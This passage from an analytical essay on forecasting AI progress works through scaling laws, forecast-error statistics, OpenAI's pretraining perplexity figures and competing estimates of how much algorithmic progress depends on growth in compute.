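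They treat the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

The drift *μ* is the average change per year, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Shocks are permanent in this model. After an unusually good year, costs continue from their new level and do not return to the old line. A forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *τ* years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated *K*², is:

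*Ξ* = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The term *τ* comes from new shocks, which add up as the forecast reaches further ahead. The term *τ*²/*m* comes from error in estimating the drift, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front appears because the forecaster must also estimate *K*. Even with a perfect estimate of the drift, the first term would remain.

The cost of memory chips, for example, fell by about 36% a year (*μ* = −0.45), with *K* = 0.38. For a five-year forecast based on 20 yearly changes, *Ξ* is 19/17 × (5 + 25/20), or about 7. The typical error is 0.38 × √7, or about 1.0 in logarithms, which is a factor of 2.7. The central forecast is a tenth of today's cost, and a typical error would put the actual cost at 4% or 29% of today's. With only five yearly changes, *Ξ* is 20 and the typical error is a factor of 5.5. Farmer and Lafond also found that good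 years tend to follow good years, and allowing for this raises the factor of 2.7 to about 3.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty for AI. Technologies that improve faster also have noisier trends, and Farmer and Lafond's fitted line is *K* = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement. METR's trend since 2019 has a yearly rate of about 1.29 in natural logarithms, faster than anything in their data, and extending the line to that rate gives a *K* of about 1.0. With six yearly changes and a forecast two years ahead, *Ξ* is 5/3 × (2 + 4/6), or 4.4. The typical error is then a factor of about 8, equivalent to reaching a given horizon about 20 months early or late. This is probably too pessimistic, since METR's series has looked smoother so far, and a line fitted to costs may not apply to task lengths. But a chart that extends METR's trend to 2028 as a single thin line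 implies far more precision than this method supports.

The 53 technologies are also a favourable sample. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Their formula therefore describes forecast errors for technologies already known to have improved over the whole record, and nobody can yet know whether AI will keep improving.

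### Forecasts that failed

Henry Adams's law of acceleration, based on coal extraction, is an early example of a failed extrapolation. As Fisher and Severini describe, Adams later extended it to "Thought", which he believed advanced with the regularity of a law of motion. The rate of progress did not become infinite by 2025, his deadline. Adams had used one measurable quantity to represent technology in general. Extending a benchmark trend and calling the result "intelligence" carries the same risk.

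Experts with detailed knowledge also extrapolate badly. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three.

Predictions that AI progress was about to stop have been no more accurate. In November 2024, Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* reported a growing belief in Silicon Valley that large models were reaching a plateau. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called the idea that scaling language models would lead to human-level AI "just a fantasy". Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face said that the "bigger is better" approach had been bound to reach a limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no wall. Epoch dates a speedup in the ECI's growth to April 2024, seven months before the article. Within about a year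 of the article, the longest horizon METR had measured was over five hours.

Some of the critics may still have been right about a narrower point. Scott Stevenson, who runs a legal software company, said that some developers were too focused on feeding models more language data. Much of the later improvement came with reinforcement learning, so returns to the older method could have been falling while total progress accelerated. Evidence of diminishing returns to one method supports a forecast of a plateau only if no other method is ready to replace it.

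A later prediction of a slowdown has a clearer mechanism. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by moving chips from other work, but once the share reaches half, moving chips can only double it, and further growth requires more total compute. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, but the period the prediction covers runs to the end of 2027.

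### Smooth inputs produce smooth outputs

The most serious mistake is to treat a smooth curve as evidence that progress causes further progress. The curve may be smooth only because the inputs grew smoothly.

Manufacturing costs show why a chart cannot settle the matter. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Let *Q* be cumulative production, growing at a rate *g*, and let *w* be the strength of the effect:

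cost ∝ *Q*^(−*w*) and *Q* ∝ *e*^(*gt*), so cost ∝ *e*^(−*wgt*)

Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts a technology's cost by 20%. If cumulative production grows 40% a year, cost falls about 10% a year. A chart of cost against time then shows a perfect exponential, and cost seems to depend only on time. If that growth drops to 10% a year, cost falls only about 3% a year, a slowdown no one could have predicted from the chart alone. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time alone and found the production-based forecasts only slightly more accurate. The two kinds of forecast usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, as one would expect if production had mostly grown at a steady rate.

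AI has the same problem, because training compute, money and staff have all grown quickly during the years on METR's and Epoch's charts. METR said it was confident that the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both could be right, since a company can also spend more on experiments and staff. Until someone separates these causes, anyone who extends the curve to 2028 assumes that the inputs will keep growing as they have.

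## Working out what more computing power buys

Researchers can separate the effect of compute from the other causes by training many models in the same way, varying the compute, and measuring how the models' prediction error changes. The formulas they fit to the results are the scaling laws that Amodei cites.

### From compute to prediction error

If a model gave the correct next token a probability *p*, its error on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 90% gives an error of 0.11, 50% gives 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. The average over a long text that the model did not see in training is its loss, *L*. The simplest scaling law is:

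*L* = *E* + *kC*^(−*α*)

Here *C* is training compute and *k* is a constant. *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a reader of a novel can't be sure what the author will name the next character. The other term, *kC*^(−*α*), is the reducible error, and the exponent *α* determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−*α*), whatever the starting point.

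Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, and some of their trends held over a more than ten-millionfold range. They left out *E*, which amounts to assuming that all of the error is reducible. Since 10^(−0.05) is 0.89, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

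Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text, it is:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

They concluded that developers should increase *N* and *D* at about the same rate, whereas Kaplan's team had put most of any extra compute into larger models. Following the new advice gets more out of the same chips, and the reducible error then falls as compute grows, with an exponent of about 0.15. Ten times the compute cuts that error by 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

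The two exponents look very different, mainly because the second formula has a floor, a loss of 1.69 that more compute can't reduce. By Hoffmann's formula, a model trained with 6 × 10²¹ FLOP has a loss of about 2.18, of which 0.49 is reducible. Ten times the compute brings the reducible part down to 0.34 and the total to 2.03. The total falls by 7%, compared with 11% in Kaplan's version. So when someone says that halving the error takes a millionfold increase in compute, it matters whether they mean the total loss or only the reducible part. In Hoffmann's formula, no amount of compute could halve a total loss of 2.18, because the floor is more than half of that.

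### Why steady gains need growing budgets

If training compute grows by a factor *g* every year, the reducible error is multiplied by *g*^(−*α*) every year. With *α* at 0.05, the error falls by 7.7% a year if compute grows fivefold each year, and by 4.5% if compute grows 2.5-fold. If each year's model uses the same compute as the last, *g* is 1 and the error stays the same, however much compute each model uses.

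Scaling laws alone are therefore weak evidence for momentum, since they imply that steady progress needs exponentially growing compute. Falling chip prices offset some of the cost. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, spending must still grow about 3.6-fold a year for compute to grow fivefold.

The industry has kept this up for a surprisingly long time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published in 2025, says that each main GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than the last. One more such step would have taken pretraining to about 10²⁷ FLOP, a million times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he did not expect a run of that size until 2027. If he is right, compute will have grown a millionfold in about eight years, or 5.6-fold a year on average. By Kaplan's formula, that total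 increase would halve the error once.

Repeating that increase would be far harder. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs at least 200,000 chips by You's estimate, and Transformer puts its length at about three months. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $900 million. A run a million times larger would cost about $900 trillion at the same price, more than seven times what the world economy produces in a year. If a dollar bought 40% more computing each year for eight years, the larger run would still cost about $60 trillion, or half of the world's yearly output. Growth in pretraining compute will have to slow well before that point, so anyone who expects progress to continue at the same pace must expect better methods to make up the difference.

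### Whether the returns are poor

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the best-known case that these returns are bad. In *The Scaling Paradox*, he accepts that scaling laws are impressively regular but argues that adding compute is a very inefficient way to reduce error, since each halving takes about a million times as much.

He makes a similar point about reasoning models in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, published by the research group Forethought. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which takes extra compute for each answer (inference compute) on top of the compute used in training. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, with two charts of its accuracy on a mathematics exam, one against training compute and the other against inference compute. Accuracy climbed steadily in both, but the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal step to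 the right multiplied the compute. If accuracy rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, moving from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times as much. Ord also warned against comparing o1 with its successor o3 on a well-known set of puzzles, because nobody had tested the two at the same cost and some of o3's higher score came from greater spending.

A company pays for a training run once and spreads the cost over all its customers, but it pays for the inference compute used for longer reasoning every time a customer asks a question.

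The main reply to Ord is that prediction error is a poor measure of usefulness. Suppose a mathematical proof is 1,000 tokens long, and all but 10 of the tokens are routine. At those 10, the model must choose the right step. If it chooses correctly 60% of the time, it completes the whole proof with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, which is too low to be useful. If it improves to 90%, the probability becomes 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Yet the average loss over the 1,000 tokens falls by only 0.004, too little to notice on most charts, because the model's predictions of the other 990 tokens haven't improved.

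Test scores suggest that real gains have been substantial. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times the effective compute, which includes better methods as well as more chips, improves a model by about one standard deviation of human ability. That is enough to take a median exam candidate to the 84th percentile. The estimate is based partly on GPT-4, which scored about one standard deviation higher on exams than GPT-3.5 and had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. It has wide error bars.

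This reply changes the estimate of how much ability each tenfold increase in effective compute adds, but one standard deviation per tenfold increase is still a logarithmic return. Steady gains in ability still require exponentially growing effective compute, so Ord could accept Redwood's estimate and keep his conclusion about cost.

Whether companies can afford the next step depends on revenue. Suppose a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion spends $1 billion on a training run, and each later run costs ten times as much as the one before. If revenue triples with every new model, the second run costs $10 billion, a third of revenue, and the third costs $100 billion, more than the company's revenue of $90 billion. If revenue instead grows tenfold with every model, each run costs a tenth of revenue and the company can keep going. Rapid growth can therefore continue for years even if each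 larger run reduces error only slightly, provided customers value the improvements enough. This feedback depends on customers and investors, who are external factors, and neither scaling laws nor exam scores predict what they will pay.

Better methods also lower the price of a given level of ability, so a fixed curve can make progress look more expensive than it is. Epoch AI's work on GPT-5 is a good example.

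### How OpenAI found a cheaper route

Late in 2024, several news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs had disappointed their developers. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* summarises the reports. OpenAI's Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini model fell short of internal expectations, and Anthropic delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest of its new models.

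The chip analysts SemiAnalysis disputed this account. They said that Claude 3.5 Opus had improved as scaling laws predicted, and that Anthropic used it to create training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Larger models cost more to run, so Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet. If a developer can transfer most of a large model's ability to a small one, it has little reason to sell the large one.

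OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. You told Transformer that OpenAI thought it was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 came out six months later. It performed better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks and probably used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains how. Epoch supposes that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. With newer post-training techniques, OpenAI could match that performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. That would cut the training cost about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million. The total cost of developing the model might not fall at all, because finding the techniques took many experiments, which also use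 compute.

OpenAI was also short of chips. It had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. Leaked figures suggest that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. Newer chips are about three times as fast, so a run 100 times as large would need around 800,000 of them for the same length of time. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and by one estimate 44% of its compute was going to serving customers. OpenAI could have waited a year for more data centres, but it was under pressure to release something better that summer.

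Reasoning models have also improved faster than non-reasoning models. The best score by a reasoning model on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.3 in October 2025, nearly 13 points a year. Epoch AI estimates the growth for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year.

There are two ways to read this episode. One is that the scaling law still held, but with a different variable. Developers had been scaling pretraining, then began scaling reinforcement learning and the length of reasoning, and capability kept rising with compute. In that case, the momentum of progress would not depend on any single method. The other is that pretraining still worked as before, and researchers found a method that needed less compute at a time when chips were scarce. In that case, the next step would depend on what else they find and how many chips they can get.

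The first reading is difficult to test, because almost any improvement can count as scaling something. To make it a law, its supporters would have to name the new variable and the expected exponent in advance. If the second reading is right, GPT-4.5's prediction error should be clearly lower than GPT-4's, even if customers preferred other models, and companies should return to larger pretraining runs once the easier gains run out or more chips arrive. Until late 2026, outsiders had no series of prediction errors for OpenAI's models to check either prediction against.

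### OpenAI's perplexity record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He hoped developers would use the measure to agree on common limits.

Perplexity is *e*^*L*, where *L* is the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is *L*. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The last column of the table converts each loss into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

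| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

The fall was uneven. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the base models (models before post-training) behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same score, despite being almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, which scored close to GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released more than a year later. The main line began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and its score had dropped a lot by GPT-6.2. Capability indexes rose quickly throughout the flat period, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training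 and longer reasoning.

From GPT-4 to the mathematics model, the loss fell by 0.15, or 16%. Whether that is a large fall depends on the floor, which OpenAI does not know. If the floor is 0.3, the reducible error fell by about a quarter, from 0.61 to 0.46. If the floor is 0.6, it nearly halved, from 0.31 to 0.16. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller falls in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. That is plausible, since the remaining errors are probably on the hardest tokens, but the data cannot confirm it while the floor is unknown. He also says that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so researchers cannot yet predict what a model can do from a forecast of its loss.

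Comparisons between companies are harder still. Each developer uses its own test text, and a model trained on a lot of code has an advantage on a test made of code. Developers also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models each have a total error of 200 in predicting the same 1,000-byte file. If one company's software splits the file into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the first model's log-perplexity is 0.80 and the second's is 1.00. Dividing by the length of the file gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman suggested this measure when Microsoft published a score for its MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft's figure, 0.819, is comparable with OpenAI's only because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text and Microsoft already split text into tokens in the same way. The score puts MAI-2 Base close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

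The same problem may affect OpenAI's own series. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and thezvi notes a concern that the chart does not correct for the change. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the flat period could hide some progress. A 5% increase in token length would raise a loss of 0.91 to about 0.96. Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

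If the series is roughly right, it supports the view that researchers found a cheaper way to improve models. GPT-4.5 did predict text better than GPT-4, as scaling laws imply, and its weakness was that other models gave customers more for less money. As OpenAI says, longer reasoning raises capability a great deal without lowering perplexity at all, so the gains from o1 and GPT-5 did not continue the same law. Pretraining also began to improve again in 2026, after Epoch's researchers had forecast that larger runs would return. This improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI attributes the sharp fall in 2026 to long-term research as well as compute, and doesn't say how much each contributed.

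The episode partly supports the argument from momentum. OpenAI lacked the chips for the training run it would otherwise have made, but its models still improved rapidly because researchers had another method ready. That method probably helped only temporarily, since developers can move only so many chips from other work to reinforcement learning. In 2025, Epoch's researchers told Transformer that post-training could probably not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. After that, improving models this way would also require more chips.

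## Testing whether algorithmic gains build up on their own

People who argue from momentum expect researchers to keep finding methods like the ones that helped OpenAI in 2025, whatever happens to the chip supply. If they are right, algorithmic progress should continue at about the same rate when training compute stops growing. Frontier training compute hasn't stopped growing for long enough to check this, so researchers test the claim indirectly, by estimating how much methods have improved and how much of that improvement depended on more compute.

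Researchers usually measure an algorithmic improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. This is the compute the old method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. If the old method needs 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 3.

### Estimates from past models

Anson Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They started with a scaling law like Hoffmann's and let the efficiency of parameters (*N*) and training text (*D*) grow exponentially with the calendar year:

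*L* = *E* + *A*/(*N* e^(*at*))^*α* + *B*/(*D* e^(*bt*))^*β*

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *a* and *b* are yearly growth rates in efficiency. If a 2020 model predicts text better than a 2016 model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, Ho's team uses the formula to attribute the difference to better methods. They found that better methods alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes the team's total gain for 2012 to 2023 as about 22,000 times.

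A newer estimate uses benchmark scores instead of prediction error. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability score *S*, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and relate it to training compute *C*:

*S* = *k* ln *C* + *b*

The slope *k* is how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the method. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a method and differ mainly in compute. The average *k* is 0.168. At the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

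The plausible range is 1 to 50, mostly because *k* is so uncertain. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a 4-fold gain per year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a 20-fold gain. On the same scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year in total. Better methods at constant compute would have added about 0.3 of those units (range 0.1 to 0.5), so they could account for between a fifth and nine tenths of the progress.

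Researchers can also measure catch-up progress, the rate of decline in the least training compute any model has used to reach a given score. For models released between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell by a factor of about 16 a year at the median score level, and nearly 60 a year with a weighted average.

### Why the estimates differ

Catch-up is faster partly because followers know that the result is possible and can train on a stronger model's answers. The catch-up figure is therefore better evidence of how quickly rivals can copy the frontier than of how quickly the frontier moves. It is also inflated when the first model to reach a score used compute inefficiently. Elon Musk's company xAI used an enormous amount of compute to make Grok 3 the first model at one score level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less. The gap reflected Grok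 3's inefficiency rather than a tenfold algorithmic improvement made that week.

The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2024 figure concerns pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Even figures that agree may measure different things. Ho's 2024 estimate, Amodei's guess of a roughly fourfold gain each year, and an estimate from the falling prices of open models all imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the price-based estimate concerns the cost of running models, while the other two concern the cost of training them.

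Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a deeper problem with the 2024 formula, which assumes that every developer has equally good methods in a given year. But some have better methods than others, and they know this when they decide how much data to use. Suppose the developer with the best methods can lead the market with a modest amount of data, while a weaker rival needs ten times as much to keep up. Comparing their models would suggest that data hardly matters. The fitted exponent on data would then be too low, and some progress that came from more data would be counted as coming from better methods.

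Experiments that hold the method fixed give a value of about 0.37 for this exponent, while the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill infers that the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. This correction applies to the growth rate, so its effect compounds over time. If it held for compute as a whole, an estimated gain of 2.7 times a year would shrink to about 12% a year.

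Whitfill does not claim that much, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the developers with the most data also have the best methods. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the formula gave estimates from 16.5% to 93%, depending on the direction of a moderate correlation between data and methods. The note is stronger evidence that past data cannot determine the rate than that the rate is low. Whitfill recommends experiments that deliberately vary compute or methods.

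### Gains that overlap

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on the Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all current language models use. They started with a modern version that had only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

The largest efficiency gain from a single component, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalization step, which keeps the network's internal values in a steady range. A better rule for adjusting the parameters gave a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of marking each token's position gave 1.44. Different schedules for the size of the parameter adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5%.

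The gains also overlapped. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gives 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times. For four improvements made to the Transformer since 2017, multiplying gives 3.55 times, but the measured total was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the analogy of a Model T engine, which might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Swapping one component at a time can therefore make each seem more valuable than it was.

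They also include estimates from other research of a 2-times gain from mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token), 3 times from better data and about 1.6 times from better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brings the combined gain to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

### An advantage that grows with compute

The missing factor of about 290 could come from scale-dependent innovations, meaning new methods whose advantage over old ones grows as developers use more compute. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of Transformers and a series of LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. They fitted a scaling law to each:

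Transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 *C*^(−0.067)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with *C*. The ratio of the two amounts is the compute-equivalent gain *G*:

*G* = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) × *C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ∝ *C*^0.39

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 to 29 times at a loss of 4.4. The early and modern Transformers had nearly equal exponents, so the benefit of most improvements made since 2017 grows little with scale.

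The researchers identified one more scale-dependent change, the switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's. They calculated the gain from this switch using Hoffmann's formula instead of measuring it. Then they extended all the results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for training compute in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
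| Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of about 1,309 times, which is 88% of the total gain of 3,360 times (ln 1,309 / ln 3,360). That total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokens, many small innovations or errors in either estimate could account for the difference.

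### Whether compute or time drives the gains

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are rates per year, which suggests that methods improve as time passes. Gundlach and colleagues argue that growth in compute may explain most of the improvement. By their figures, the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with model size, so if models kept getting larger, an analyst who compared each new one with an LSTM would report steady algorithmic progress even if nobody discovered anything new.

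The choice of older method for comparison can therefore determine the answer. A series of ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at 2 times. Better methods would have given a small developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP a gain of only about 20 times over the whole period, less than the 32 times that Moore's law gives in ten years.

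Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how much estimates of algorithmic progress could depend on the scale of compute. It uses an earlier version of Gundlach's results, which ran to 2025 and gave a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain falls to 155-fold, and the doubling time for efficiency lengthens from about 7 months to about 13. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, a one-time invention.

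These results remove much of the evidence that discoveries compound on their own. Many researchers building on one another's work would leave the same record as one very good design run on ever more chips. Gundlach's group is fairly cautious, and MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* says only that their result "may imply" that compute drives what looks like algorithmic progress.

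Scale-dependence does support a weaker form of momentum. As Forethought argues, larger budgets make good methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 at today's scale, and somebody would probably find it soon. So a government that tried to hold back research on methods would probably fail if it let compute grow. Internal research dynamics may therefore be strong while compute is growing but much weaker otherwise.

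### How far to trust the result

The largest Transformers in Gundlach's scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters. At 40 tokens per parameter, training one took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the fitted lines to about 65,000 times as much compute. The estimated total gain is 3,360-fold, but changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Fixing the lines in a different way widens the range to between 17 and 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress in all these cases, so their share is a more robust result than the total.

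The comparison also depends on how well the researchers trained their LSTMs. Developers spent years learning to scale Transformers, but there is very little research on scaling LSTMs, so better training settings might narrow the gap. Still, results from larger models also show a large advantage for the Transformer. At 2017 levels of compute, the fitted lines put that advantage at about 77 times, and Ho's 2024 paper puts it at 60 times. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates 20 to 50 times, using translation results published with the original Transformer. These estimates are reasonable evidence that the advantage was already large at scales well above Gundlach's experiments, but they don't show that it kept growing at the same rate afterwards.

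Gundlach and colleagues may even understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. They count mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One finds a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other finds a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

Data quality is a bigger gap, because Gundlach's team did not test it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might be better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold from better recipes.

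Patel and Han measured these gains at a fixed amount of training compute, so some algorithmic progress doesn't depend on larger training runs. But this progress was slower than the usual estimates. Recipe and data together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, compared with 2.7 times in the 2024 estimate. The gains again seem to overlap. Multiplying the two separate gains, 12 and 3.7, gives 44, but 1.57 times a year for six years gives only 15. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because their effects on test scores roughly add up, but the compute-equivalent gains don't multiply.

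Better data may also help less at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality text, so filtering helps it, whereas a large model can benefit from that text. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until unfiltered data worked best. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are also selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can only improve the data so much. Synthetic data, which models write, might extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test it.

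The largest omission is post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, but they leave it out of their total. Nobody has published a clean measurement of how the gains from reinforcement learning change with scale. Forethought thinks they probably grow, since a developer can only reward success if the model sometimes succeeds, and small models often don't. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) similarly argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because the underlying models had become good enough to earn some reward. This is plausible but far from proven. Gundlach's 88% describes pretraining up to 2023, and it may not hold for AI progress in 2026 because reinforcement learning has contributed much of the recent progress.

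### Discoveries that need little compute

An innovation can need a lot of compute to be useful but very little to discover. To find methods that help at any scale, Sanderson and colleagues trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three methods that they call compute-independent gave a combined efficiency gain of 3.5 times on the smaller model. Two less resource-intensive versions of attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer relates tokens to one another, made the smaller model 33% and 48% less efficient but left the larger one's efficiency roughly unchanged.

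Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models could keep improving if compute were frozen, although the most valuable innovations tend to need scale. Their results support the second claim better than the first. The combined gain from the "compute-independent" methods fell from 3.5 times on the smaller model to 1.8 times on the larger one. They stopped training long before either model had finished learning, which may explain some of the fall, but methods that lose half their benefit when a model doubles in size are poor evidence for progress at the frontier. The smaller model's results do favour compounding, because the three separate gains multiply to 3.65, close to the measured combined gain of 3.5. Innovations therefore don't always overlap as much as they did in Gundlach's study.

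In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had needed to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. (He is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) Researchers could have developed half of these innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concludes that a cap on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

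A cap that blocks half of the innovations need not block half of the gain. In Gundlach's reconstruction, two of the many changes account for nearly all of the gain, so the effect of a cap depends on which innovations it blocks. A cap probably wouldn't have blocked the Transformer. By Sanderson's figures, its inventors used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train the larger version, and GPT-2 took about 10²¹, so a cap at that level leaves room for more than 40 such runs. The most valuable innovation of the period therefore took little compute to find, and most of its value came later, when developers used far more compute.

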